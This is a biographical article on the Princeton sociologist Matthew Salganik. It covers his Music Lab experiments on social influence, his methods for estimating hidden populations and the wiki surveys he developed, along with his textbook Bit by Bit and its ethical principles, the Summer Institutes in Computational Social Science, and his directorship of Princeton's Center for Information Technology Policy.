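# Matthew Salganik, sociologist and computational social scientist

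## Who is Matthew Salganik, and what posts has he held?

Matthew Salganik is an American computational social scientist and the Alexander Stewart 1886 Professor of Sociology at Princeton University. He first became known for an online experiment on why some songs become hits. Since then he has developed ways to count groups of people that no list covers, written the textbook *Bit by Bit*, and tested how well machine learning can predict what happens in people's lives. His homepage also lists affiliations with three Princeton centers that cut across departments, the Princeton AI Lab, Princeton Precision Health, and the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He ran CITP, a joint center of the engineering and public affairs schools, from 2019 to 2022.

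Computational social science is the study of social behavior with digital data, online experiments and computing methods. In the 1990s, sociologists studying behavior mostly had to rely on surveys, interviews or small laboratory studies. By the early 2000s, when Salganik was in graduate school, people had begun to use websites for many everyday activities, such as finding music, keeping up with friends and arguing over encyclopedia entries. Websites record what their users do, and researchers can study existing sites or build their own.

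Online experiments could be much larger than laboratory ones. Salganik told the *Princeton Weekly Bulletin*, for its profile *Web of possibilities* (2008), to imagine filling Madison Square Garden and having everyone there take part in a study. Online experiments could also be more realistic, since people downloading songs at their own computers are doing what they would do anyway, and the artificial setting of a laboratory is less likely to distort the result. But bored visitors can close the browser, so Salganik doubted that researchers could simply copy laboratory experiments onto a web page, and wanted new designs that allowed for people leaving at any moment. He said at the time that the internet had "only started to change the way we do social science".

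### Training

Salganik earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Emory University in 1998. Before graduate school, he worked at the US Census Bureau on a project that checked the accuracy of the 2000 census. In 2003 he earned a master's degree in sociology at Cornell University under Douglas Heckathorn, who devised respondent-driven sampling. Researchers use that method to survey groups that have no list to sample from, such as people who inject drugs, by having members recruit one another into the study.

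The census job and the master's thesis both dealt with people whom an ordinary count misses. A census statistician at least has a count to check, but there is none for people who inject drugs, and health agencies still need the numbers. By 2008, the *Princeton Weekly Bulletin* reported, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using respondent-driven sampling to study drug users in the 25 biggest US cities, and Salganik had gone to the agency to present his thesis findings.

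Salganik finished his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007, with Duncan Watts as his adviser. Watts had trained outside sociology, studying physics in Australia and taking a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics at Cornell. In 1998 he and the mathematician Steven Strogatz published a mathematical account of "small-world" networks, in which a short chain of acquaintances links almost any two members of a very large population. Watts joined Columbia's sociology department in 2000 and founded a research team there, the Collective Dynamics Group. Its members included Salganik and Peter Dodds, who wrote up the song experiment with Salganik and Watts. Salganik, who had a mathematics degree, built a music website for his dissertation, and more than 27,000 people took part. Few other sociology departments of the period would probably have supported such a project.

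In the acknowledgments of *Bit by Bit*, Salganik writes that his dissertation, which Watts supervised, got him excited about social research in the digital age, and that the book would not exist without his experience in graduate school. He thanked Watts by name again in 2019, when Columbia gave him an alumni award. Watts left Columbia for Yahoo's research laboratory in 2007, but the two were still publishing together in 2020 and 2021, in large groups of authors writing about the state of their field.

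### The Princeton appointments

Princeton hired Salganik as an assistant professor in the fall of 2007, his first faculty job. Robert Wuthnow, then chair of the sociology department, told the *Princeton Weekly Bulletin* that Salganik was one of several new assistant professors using the internet to study hard social questions, and singled out the way he combined it with applied mathematics. Devah Pager, a colleague in the department, said that his web experiments had drawn interest from ecology, psychology, computer science and applied mathematics. In his first year he taught a graduate seminar on web-based social research and began making an online game with one of its students, the ecologist Adrian de Froment, and a professional video game designer. The game was meant to find out when people will put a common good, such as a fish stock, ahead of their own gain.

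He became a full professor on July 1, 2013. Princeton University's *Board approves 14 promotions* (2013) lists him as one of three new full professors, with the political scientist Kosuke Imai and the poet Tracy K. Smith. He received his named chair in July 2025. Salganik calls this a promotion, though his rank did not change, because Princeton gives endowed professorships to people who are already full professors. Such a chair usually carries the name of a large donor, as *The Daily Princetonian* (2026) explains, and the holder generally keeps it until leaving, retiring, dying or moving to another chair. A university spokesperson told the newspaper that the holders represent "the upper echelon" of the full professors in scholarship, teaching and administrative service.

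His tie to Princeton's Office of Population Research is older, and its current status is less clear. The office is a center for demography, the statistical study of populations. Frank Notestein founded it in 1936, which makes it one of the oldest such centers in the United States, according to the catalog entry for the *Office of Population Research Newsletters and Annual Reports*. It supports doctoral students in demography and shares data with population researchers elsewhere. A grant record on the database Grantome lists six areas of research at the office: biosocial interactions, health and wellbeing, migration and development, children and families, education and stratification, and data and methods.

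Much of Salganik's work fits the office's subject, demography, including estimating how many people inject drugs or how many adults die in a country with poor death records. The office also keeps a public data archive. In July 2008 he put all the data from his dissertation there so that others could repeat and extend the analysis, and in 2015 he added the data behind his "wiki surveys", online surveys to which respondents can add their own answers.

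Whether he still belongs to the office is uncertain. The undated *About the Author* note on the *Bit by Bit* website lists it among his affiliations, and he also gave it on a July 2025 working paper about life histories written out as text. A year later, it was missing from his homepage. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026), on which Salganik is the last author, lists only the sociology department and CITP as his affiliations. His connection to the office seems to have weakened and may have ended. But these omissions are not conclusive, because the list on his homepage begins with "including" and academics often leave an affiliation off a paper that had nothing to do with it.

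### Years away from Princeton

Salganik has spent four academic years since 2013 at other institutions, and his choices reflect a shift in his interests from digital data in general to machine learning.

In 2013–14 Salganik was a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York City, in its computational social science group. Watts, who had helped found the laboratory the year before, was working there. In 2015–16 Salganik was a visiting professor with the Social Technologies Lab at Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York. He wrote parts of *Bit by Bit* during these two leaves and says Cornell Tech was the right place to finish it. In May 2012 he had announced on his homepage that the book would be out in 2014, but it appeared in late 2017.

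Salganik next served as a professor in residence at *The New York Times*, in 2018–19. While there, he and Robin Lee audited the machine learning system that the paper uses to moderate readers' comments. They made part of the work public in April 2020.

The system was a good object of study for a sociologist because it affected which readers got heard, and on which subjects. The *Times* had long kept tight control of its comment sections, opening them only on selected articles and having moderators screen comments before they appeared. In June 2017 it introduced software called Moderator. Roberts (2017) reported in *Fortune* that the software relied on machine learning from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, and that the paper meant to use it to open far more articles to comment while keeping abusive posts out. Rajadesingan, in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement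 Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, later found that the number of articles with comment sections rose when the system came in, but less for contentious social issues than for other topics. That study concerns where the newspaper chose to allow comments, whereas Salganik and Lee had examined the machine learning system itself.

In 2022–23, directly after his term at CITP, he was a member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research institute in Princeton. According to the institute's *Matthew Salganik*, he studied the limits of machine learning for predicting social systems. He intended this to include predicting outcomes for a specific person and for a whole society, such as the outbreak of a war. Most of what he has published on the question since then is about individual people and families. In June 2023 he joined the institute's working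 group on AI policy and governance.

Alongside his university work, Salganik has also served on the board of directors of Mathematica, a company that does research on public policy. Mathematica (2018) announced in August 2018 that he had joined 14 other members on the board. He said he hoped to help the company "reimagine the ways that policymakers and program leaders gather and use data". His board profile was still on its website in March 2026. Since 2025 he has sat on the advisory committee of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that records experts' predictions about AI and checks them against what happens.

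His research funding has come from a similar mix of sources. Public bodies have paid for much of his work on hidden populations. The National Institutes of Health gave him a grant in 2012 for one of his counting methods, and the United Nations program on HIV/AIDS has also funded him. Google supported the website on which he runs wiki surveys, and Facebook gave him a grant in 2015 for research on computational social science and social networks. Both companies run the kind of platforms that people in his field study, but such funding is common because the companies hold so much of the data.

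### Honors

Salganik has won awards both for particular papers and for his body of work. He has twice won the Outstanding Article Award of the American Sociological Association's Mathematical Sociology Section, most recently in 2018 for "Generalizing the network scale-up method", written with Dennis Feehan of the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers using the scale-up method ask people how many members of a hidden population they know, then estimate the group's size from the answers. According to the abstract in the association's *Mathematical Sociologist* (2018), the basic version rests on doubtful assumptions, while the new estimator works even when people do not mix at random and do not always know that an acquaintance belongs to the group. The new estimator requires a second sample, drawn from the hidden population. Feehan and Salganik shared the prize with Joscha Legewie and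 Merlin Schaeffer, who had studied conflict at the blurred boundaries between ethnic neighborhoods.

Salganik won the earlier award in 2005, almost certainly for a paper that came out of his time at Cornell, *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2004), written with Heckathorn. It showed how to get estimates from a sample whose members recruit each other, with a bias that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The song experiment was not published until 2006, after the award. If the 2005 award was for this paper, both of his mathematical sociology prizes are for work on hidden populations, not for the experiment that made him known outside the discipline.

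Salganik's third article prize, the American Statistical Association's 2008 Outstanding Statistical Application Award, was probably for *How many people do you know in prison?*, which was published two years earlier and fits the award's description well. He wrote it as a doctoral student with two Columbia statisticians, Tian Zheng and Andrew Gelman. They studied how widely people's answers varied on survey questions like the one in the title. If everyone were equally likely to know a prisoner, the counts would differ only by chance and by how many people each respondent knows. Variation beyond that suggests that some people's social circles contain many prisoners while other people's contain none.

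In 2015, eight years after his doctorate, Salganik received the Leo Goodman Award from the ASA Methodology Section. It recognizes contributions to sociological methods, or inventive uses of them, by scholars no more than 15 years past the doctorate. In 2019, Columbia's graduate school of arts and sciences gave him its Outstanding Recent Alumni Award, which is for people who finished within the past 15 years and did exceptionally well early in their careers. He received the 2021 William F. Ogburn Mid-Career Award from the ASA's section on communication, information technologies and media for a sustained body of research in those areas. Also in 2021, Princeton's engineering school commended him for his teaching of Limits to Prediction, a graduate seminar he ran with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

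## What did his web experiments and survey methods show?

Salganik's web experiments showed that when people can see what others have chosen, success becomes more unequal and harder to predict. His survey methods use people's social ties to study groups that have no membership list, and he has spent much of his career testing how far those methods can be trusted.

### The Music Lab experiments

Experts often fail to predict which songs, books and films will be hits, even though hits sell many times more than the average and so might be expected to stand out in quality. Eight publishers, for example, turned down the first Harry Potter book. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested an explanation for both the size of hits and their unpredictability, which is that people follow one another, so a small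 early lead that is partly luck can grow into a large one. Sales figures show only what happened once, so the researchers ran the same market several times to see whether a different song could have won.

They built a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. A college radio DJ and a music editor recognized none of them. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States. Participants picked a song, rated it from one to five stars as it played, and could then download it for free.

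The website randomly assigned one in five participants to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the rest at random among eight parallel "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with all counts at zero and had the same songs and the same mix of people, so a song's quality could not explain why it did well in one world and badly in another.

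The researchers ran this design twice, with about 7,000 new participants each time, to compare two strengths of social influence. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The ranked list had a much stronger effect. Participants in the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time in the first experiment, and almost a 50% chance in the second.

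The researchers measured inequality in the songs' shares of downloads with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song gets all the downloads. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report that the coefficient in the first experiment was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second experiment, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds, so every world was more unequal than any in the first experiment.

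Their measure of unpredictability was how much a song's share differed from world to world. For song $i$, with share $m_{i,j}$ in world $j$, it is the average difference over all pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \text{average of } |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}| \text{ over all pairs of worlds } j, k$$

Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and averaging $u_i$ over the 48 songs gives one number for the whole market. Some variation would occur even if nobody influenced anybody. To measure this, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another clearly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was also about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but Salganik and Watts acknowledge that this increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p of about 0.06). The 2006 article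 doesn't include this caution.

The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another, but success was not pure chance. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though almost any other result was possible. In the later article they called this measure "appeal", because the songs a group of listeners likes are not necessarily good.

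Even knowing exactly how appealing each song was would have helped little in predicting its success. In the second experiment, someone who knew every song's share in the independent group could have predicted the shares in an influence world with only 16% less error than someone who guessed that all songs would have equal shares.

A third experiment suggests one reason why good songs can fail. Its 2,930 participants were older and more international, and those in its two influence worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. Success was about as unequal as before but seemed somewhat more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because participants listened to more songs, so appealing ones were less likely to go unheard. That fits *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), in which Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues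 reanalyzed data from the first two experiments and found that social influence affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed participants an inverted popularity ranking, in which the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and then let the market continue. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The false ranking also weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

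It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real markets. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger there because of marketing, reviews and media attention, and because people choose among many more products and can talk about them. But good songs had little chance to be noticed in the experiments. In each of the first two, the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, while real listeners have years to discover a good song. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could recover if enough people resist the crowd and choose it, since their choices give others a reason to do the same.

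*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on a real discussion site in which researchers gave a false first vote to some of more than 100,000 comments. A false upvote attracted more upvotes. Other users corrected a false downvote by voting the comment back up, and it ended no worse off than comments left alone.

The Music Lab experiments show that social influence can turn chance into large differences in success, but not how much of any actual hit's success was luck. Salganik and Watts call the balance between appeal and noise in real markets an open question.

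### Respondent-driven sampling

Music Lab participants influenced one another's choices. People surveyed through respondent-driven sampling recruit one another, so their answers are not independent either. Researchers, including Salganik, took several years to see how much this reduces the precision of the estimates.

Researchers use respondent-driven sampling because random sampling is impractical for small, stigmatized groups. If one adult in a hundred injects drugs, finding 500 of them takes about 50,000 interviews, and many would not admit it to a stranger. In respondent-driven sampling, researchers start with a few members of the group and give them coupons to pass on to other members they know. Rolston (2016) explains in *Sociology* that when someone arrives with a coupon, that person and the recruiter both receive a small cash reward, and the newcomer gets coupons to hand out. In Curitiba,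 Brazil, a study that began with five drug users reached 303.

Popular people are over-represented in such a sample. Someone whom 20 other drug users know has 20 people who might pass on a coupon, while someone with two such contacts has only two. To correct for this, researchers give each participant a weight of one divided by the number of people they know in the group. If $d_i$ is that number for participant $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 if the participant has HIV and 0 if not, the estimated share of the group with HIV is

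$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i f_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}$$

Suppose that 60 participants know ten other drug users each, and 40 participants know five each. The first group's weights add up to 6 and the second's to 8, so the first group makes up 60% of the sample but an estimated 43% of the population.

Salganik and Heckathorn showed in 2004 that, under certain assumptions, such estimates are close to right on average. But a health agency usually has only one sample, and the estimate from a single sample can still be far off.

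In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (2010), Sharad Goel, then a researcher at Yahoo, and Salganik measured how far off the method's estimates could be. They used 85 social networks that other researchers had already mapped, so the right answers were known. One covered 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug injectors and their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. On each network they simulated 10,000 surveys of 500 people. Each survey started with ten participants, and everyone could recruit up to three others.

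They simulated favorable conditions, in which participants chose at random among their contacts, never refused, and correctly reported how many people they knew. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied widely from one simulated survey to the next. Statisticians measure this variation with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. The typical design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11 in Colorado Springs. With a design effect of 10, a survey of 500 people is only as precise as a random sample of 50.

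Much of the problem comes from what Salganik calls bottlenecks, places where few ties connect one part of a group to another. If drug users in two neighborhoods rarely know each other, recruitment that starts in one may hardly reach the other, and the result depends heavily on where it started. Goel and Salganik (2009) had pointed out that a bottleneck can distort estimates of other traits too. A divide between racial groups, for example, can make an estimate of the share of women less precise. Recruiting several people at once can add to the problem, because an early participant's part of the network may then fill much of the sample. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (2015) notes that the standard mathematical model had each participant recruit exactly one other.

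The results counted against Salganik's 2006 suggestion that researchers plan for a design effect of 2. They also showed that the standard way to calculate confidence intervals for these surveys, which he had developed, would have made researchers far too sure of their results. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but in the simulations his typically did so only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

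As a result, public health researchers can miss a real change. To reliably detect a fall in unsafe injection from 40% to 30%, they need about 350 people in each of two simple random samples. With a design effect of 5, they need 1,750 in each sample, far more than nearly all the studies had. Goel and Salganik concluded that the method, as practiced, might not suit some of the disease monitoring for which agencies were using it.

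School friendships are a poor stand-in for ties among drug users, and the Colorado Springs network probably had gaps. But the problem appeared in both kinds of network and persisted when Goel and Salganik altered them. Real surveys are also likely to do worse than simulations in which everyone cooperates. In *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) tested the method in Uganda on a population they could also survey in full. The sample was broadly representative, but where it was biased, the standard corrections did not help.

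Salganik criticized respondent-driven sampling but kept working on it. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Gile, Johnston and Salganik, 2012) presented checks that researchers can use to find problems in their own data, and in 2015 he helped write reporting standards for such studies. Other statisticians have worked on better measures of uncertainty. *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling* (Green, McCormick and Raftery, 2020) gave a mathematical justification for one that accounts for the branching pattern of recruitment. Such measures show the uncertainty but do not reduce it. After Salganik's criticism, *Our health counts*, a health survey of Inuit in Ottawa, still cited his earlier advice for a design effect of 2.

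### The network scale-up method

Respondent-driven sampling can estimate what share of drug users have HIV, but does not by itself show how many drug users there are. For that, Salganik has worked on the network scale-up method, which in its basic form relies on ordinary residents' reports and does not require finding any drug users at all. The formula is

$$\text{size of hidden group} = \frac{\text{drug users whom respondents know}}{\text{all people whom respondents know}} \times \text{total population}$$

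If 1,000 respondents know 200 people each and report 400 drug users in all, then 0.2% of their 200,000 acquaintances are drug users. In a city of one million, that gives an estimate of 2,000 drug users. Few people can say offhand how many others they know, so researchers usually estimate the number by asking how many people they know in groups of known size, such as people with a particular first name.

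The basic formula assumes that drug users know as many people as everyone else does, and that all their acquaintances know about the drug use. Neither is likely. People may lose touch with others when they start using drugs, or hide their drug use from colleagues and relatives. Respondents then report too few drug users, and the estimate is too low.

Feehan and Salganik's generalized estimator of 2016 corrects for both problems by looking at each acquaintance from the other side. Every time a resident correctly reports knowing a drug user, there is a drug user whom that resident knows to be one. The number of drug users is therefore the total number of such reports that the whole city would make, divided by the average number of residents who would report each drug user:

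$$\text{size of hidden group} = \frac{\text{reports that the whole city would make}}{\text{average number of people who would report each member}}$$

In the example, 1,000 respondents made 400 reports, so a million residents would make 400,000. The basic method in effect assumes that 200 people would report each drug user, which again gives 2,000. But suppose drug users know only 150 people on average, and a third of those people don't know about the drug use. Then only 100 people would report each drug user, and the estimate doubles to 4,000.

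The new denominator comes from the second sample, in which drug users report whom they know and which of those people know about their drug use. Needing this second sample makes the method somewhat less convenient, and recruiting it through respondent-driven sampling also makes the estimate less precise. The corrected formula still gives a wrong estimate if residents report people who do not use drugs.

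Salganik and Feehan have since adapted the approach to estimate deaths. In countries with poor death records, they ask survey respondents about people they knew who have died. They tried this in Rwanda, and in a 2024 working paper they checked such estimates against high-quality death records in 27 cities.

### Wiki surveys

Respondent-driven sampling changes who answers a survey, and scale-up changes whom they answer about. Wiki surveys, which Salganik developed with Karen Levy, let respondents help write the possible answers. In an ordinary survey, researchers choose these in advance and can miss something important. Interviews can produce answers researchers didn't expect, but they are slow and their results are hard to tally. Salganik launched a free website, All Our Ideas, in February 2010 to combine the strengths of surveys and interviews.

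An organization begins a wiki survey with a question and a few possible answers. The website shows each visitor two of the answers and asks which is better. Visitors can vote on as many pairs as they like and add their own answers for others to vote on. A statistical model uses all the votes to estimate how likely each answer is to beat another picked at random, and ranks the answers by that estimate.

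Wikipedia used All Our Ideas to collect and rank ideas for its fundraising banners. Salganik reported in January 2012 that people had uploaded more than 1,500 ideas and cast more than 100,000 votes between pairs of them in about two weeks. There were over 1.1 million possible pairs, so most probably never came up for a vote. A model can still rank the ideas, because two ideas that were never compared with each other may have been compared with some of the same other ideas. But the ranking reflects the views of whoever chose to vote, and the most active visitors can have the most influence on it. Wikipedia could use it to decide which banners to try, but not to learn what its readers as a whole preferred.

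## What has he done as an author, teacher and center director?

Salganik has put much of his effort into helping others do computational social science. He wrote a textbook, *Bit by Bit*, co-founded a network of free summer schools, and directed CITP, which connects researchers with policymakers. More recently he has worked on AI policy and on standards for research that uses machine learning, mostly as one member of a large group.

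### Bit by Bit

*Bit by Bit* grew out of the seminar on web-based research that Salganik began teaching in 2007. In Mathematica's interview *Princeton's Matthew Salganik Discusses the Evolving Intersection of Data and Social Science* (2023), he said that his students read papers one at a time and that nothing in the papers showed how they fit together. According to the book's acknowledgments, Paul DiMaggio, then a Princeton sociologist, was the first to suggest writing it. Salganik wrote for social scientists who want to do more data science and data scientists who want to do more social science. The book teaches no programming, and he tried to make it accessible to anyone who can read *The New York Times*.

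Much of the book is about the difference between "found" and "designed" data. Companies and governments collect found data for their own purposes, such as running a website or administering a law, and researchers put it to a new use. Researchers create designed data themselves, with a survey or an experiment, to answer a particular question. Salganik used these terms in Princeton University's *Salganik explores the future of social science research and academic publishing*, but in the book he calls them "readymades" and "custommades". He compares the first to *Fountain*, a urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art, and the second to *David*, which Michelangelo spent three years making.

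In *Bit by Bit*, Salganik lists three common traits of found data that generally help researchers and seven that generally hinder them. Found datasets are big and keep growing, and the people in them rarely change their behavior because a researcher might be watching. But the datasets are often incomplete, hard to get, unrepresentative of the wider population, full of spam and errors, and sensitive. They also drift, because a platform's users and features change. Finally, a platform's algorithms influence the behavior it records. Music Lab's ranked lists were designed to influence downloads, and someone who had only the download records could have mistaken the effect of the ranking for a difference in taste.

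Google Flu Trends is one of Salganik's examples of both the promise and the risks. Google used what people typed into its search engine to estimate how many had the flu. The estimates became less accurate as Google changed the search engine to serve its business rather than to track disease. Google eventually shut the project down.

Salganik wants researchers to combine digital records with surveys and experiments so that each makes up for what the other lacks. A health researcher who trusts only randomized trials, for example, has to ignore a growing mass of electronic medical records. The book opens with a study from Rwanda, in which Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues had the call records of about 1.5 million phone customers, but the records did not show how wealthy the customers were. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 of them by phone, which was too few for a detailed map of poverty.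 They then trained a model to predict the survey answers from the call records and used it to estimate the wealth of the rest.

### The four ethical principles

Digital tools let researchers observe millions of people and experiment on them without their knowledge. In *Bit by Bit*, Salganik argues that this power is growing faster than the norms, rules and laws that govern it. He told Mathematica that data scientists tend to think about ethics case by case, without any framework, while many social scientists simply do what their university's ethics board allows. He finds both approaches incomplete and recommends that researchers reason from four principles.

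Salganik says that nothing in the principles is philosophically new. As he explains in *Bit by Bit*, they come from two US government reports. A national commission wrote the Belmont Report of 1979 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived almost 400 Black men with syphilis and denied them effective treatment for almost 40 years. The Menlo Report of 2011 adapted these ideas to research on information technology and added a fourth principle to Belmont's three.

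One disputed study that Salganik discusses is Emotional Contagion. For a week in January 2012, researchers from Facebook and Cornell experimented on about 700,000 Facebook users to test whether emotions spread from person to person. They hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, and compared each with a control group. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. *Bit by Bit* describes an enormous outcry after the study came out, and the journal printed a rare "editorial expression of concern".

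The first principle, Respect for Persons, counts most clearly against the study. The researchers decided for everyone, but Salganik writes in *Bit by Bit* that under this principle participants get to decide, even when researchers think an experiment is harmless.

The second, Beneficence, requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits and to improve the balance where they can. In *Bit by Bit*, Salganik suggests that the researchers could have tried to exclude people under 18 and others who might react badly. They could also have used more efficient statistics to need fewer participants, and offered help to anyone who seemed harmed.

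Justice, the third principle, is about sharing the risks and benefits of research fairly. It seems less of a problem here, since the researchers drew on Facebook users in general rather than a vulnerable group. Under the fourth, Respect for Law and Public Interest, researchers should obey the law and be open about what they do. The study was fairly open, because the researchers published it. Some commentators believe companies learned from the outcry to keep running such experiments but stop talking about them. If so, the outcry made companies less accountable.

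Salganik avoids simply calling the study unethical. In *Bit by Bit*, he writes that yes-or-no verdicts polarize debate, and that researchers whose work is labeled "ethical" may feel no need to improve it. His approach is useful for finding ways to improve a study, but less useful for deciding whether the study should happen at all when the principles conflict. For instance, asking people for permission to alter their mood could change how they react and spoil the experiment. He acknowledges that applying the principles can require difficult balancing.

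### Open review, reception and prizes

In 2016, while expert reviewers were reading the manuscript for Princeton University Press, Salganik put the whole text online for anyone to annotate. The experts often commented on larger matters, such as whether the book needed a chapter on analyzing text. Online readers told him which sentences were confusing, and some researchers commented on his descriptions of their studies. Readers had left more than 100 comments by the time Princeton University reported on the project, and he thanks 42 of these readers by username in the book.

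He also used software to translate the manuscript into 100 languages and, with a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, released his open-review software for other authors. Salganik believes that the free version increased sales, though there is no way to know how the book would have sold without it. On the day the book came out, he emailed everyone who had left an address on the website. The book reached first place in Amazon's narrow category for social science research methodology.

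David Lazer, a political scientist and one of the early leaders of computational social science, reviewed *Bit by Bit* in *Science* in January 2018. In the extract on the book's website, he calls it "90% textbook, 10% biography", praises its clear writing, and recommends it for advanced undergraduate and graduate courses on research methods. The extract contains no criticism, as is normal for a promotional quotation.

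Salganik himself has pointed out some gaps. In an interview recorded in December 2022, he told Mathematica that using machine learning as one step in a study, for example to label images, had turned out to be statistically trickier than it seemed when he wrote the book. He thought the biggest omission was the effect of technology on society, such as whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Rather than a second edition, he said, he was writing a new book about predicting the future.

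*Bit by Bit* won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers in 2019 and the 2022 Book Award from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which is only for books at least three years old. The age requirement pleased Salganik, who had tried to write a book that would last and so said little about particular platforms. He had seen how quickly platforms can fade. In 2007 his seminar spent a week on virtual worlds such as Second Life, which many people then expected to become important for social research.

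### The Summer Institutes

Salganik and Chris Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, founded the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science (SICSS) in 2017, with money from the Russell Sage Foundation. The first institute brought 30 graduate students, postdocs and junior faculty, chosen from about 300 applicants, to Princeton for two weeks, free of charge. The founders livestreamed the program for those who could not come, but soon realized that much of its value came from being there with other participants.

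So in 2018 they began letting former participants run partner sites at their own institutions, with seven sites that year. Local students watched the livestream from Duke together and learned from nearby researchers, as the Community Data Science Collective's *Summer Institute in Computational Social Science* describes.

Most sites now spend one week on lectures and group exercises and a second on research projects in interdisciplinary teams. According to SICSS's *Host a Partner Location*, the organizers of each site must include a former participant and a faculty member or senior employee of a sponsoring institution. They cannot charge for the training, and they must share any materials they develop so that others can use them. An in-person site costs at least about $11,000, and most hosts find the money themselves.

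The list of locations on the SICSS website gives these totals, including the main site in the early years:

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 32 | 29 | 24 | 25 | 26 |

The program grew quickly after the pandemic forced it online in 2020, peaked in 2022, and has been fairly stable since 2024. Some of the later site counts may be slightly too high, because the list includes sites that had not yet set their dates. The program has also become much more international. Six of the eight sites in 2018 were in the United States, compared with nine of the 26 listed for 2026, which also include Ouagadougou, Karachi, Nairobi and Jakarta. Neither Princeton nor Duke has been on the list since 2022, so the program seems able to run without a main site at either founder's university.

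Some hosts have adapted the program to their own interests. Howard University and Mathematica, on whose board Salganik sits, created the first site at a historically Black university and focused its coursework on anti-Black racism and inequity. Individual sites are small. ODISSEI, a Dutch organization that supports social science research, planned to invite about 20 people to its Rotterdam site in June 2026. If that is typical, roughly 500 people a year attend worldwide. In ODISSEI's podcast *The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science with Chris Bail*, Bail calls the participants' own projects the heart of the program, because people can experiment and learn even from projects that fail.

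A new source of money could put pressure on the program's rule that funders have no influence on content. For 2026, sites could apply for funding through Tech for Open Minds, an initiative on how digital technologies affect open-mindedness, humility and polarization. Applicants had to show how their curriculum and research would serve its mission. Sites that find money elsewhere can teach what they like, but $11,000 may be hard to raise in some of the places the program has recently reached.

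### Directing CITP

Salganik became interim director of CITP in July 2019, about 15 years after the computer scientist Ed Felten started the center, and began a two-year term as director on July 1, 2020. CITP's researchers study subjects such as privacy, cryptocurrency, online misinformation and fairness in machine learning, and work directly with policymakers. Salganik said in *CITP* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020) that the center takes its research out into the world and brings the world's problems in for researchers to work on.

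The center's biggest new program was its technology policy clinic, which opened in spring 2019, a few months before Salganik took over. Mihir Kshirsagar, who had worked for the New York State attorney general, led the clinic, which was loosely modeled on law school clinics, where students work on real cases.

Salganik's best example of the clinic's work was a workshop with the Federal Trade Commission in fall 2019. It dealt with dark patterns, which are web designs that may deceive people, such as a countdown clock for an offer that will not end. Journalists had written about them, but nobody knew how common they were. CITP researchers, including Narayanan and Jonathan Mayer, partly automated the search, so they could study dark patterns on a much larger scale than before. Kshirsagar had contacts at the commission, and its staff came to Princeton to discuss how the research could help them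 protect consumers. The staff also described problems they were seeing, which gave the researchers new ideas.

The clinic also invited organizations to bring it problems. CITP's researchers and students asked questions, worked on each problem for a week, and presented their suggestions. The Wikimedia Foundation and *The New York Times* took part, as did a member of the Federal Election Commission who wanted to combat disinformation about voting.

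The Public Interest Technology Summer Fellowship began in 2020 under Salganik. Many government agencies want to hire people with technical skills but lack the recruiting operations of large technology companies, so students have trouble finding these jobs. In its first summer, the program placed nine undergraduates in remote positions at the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the New York City mayor's office.

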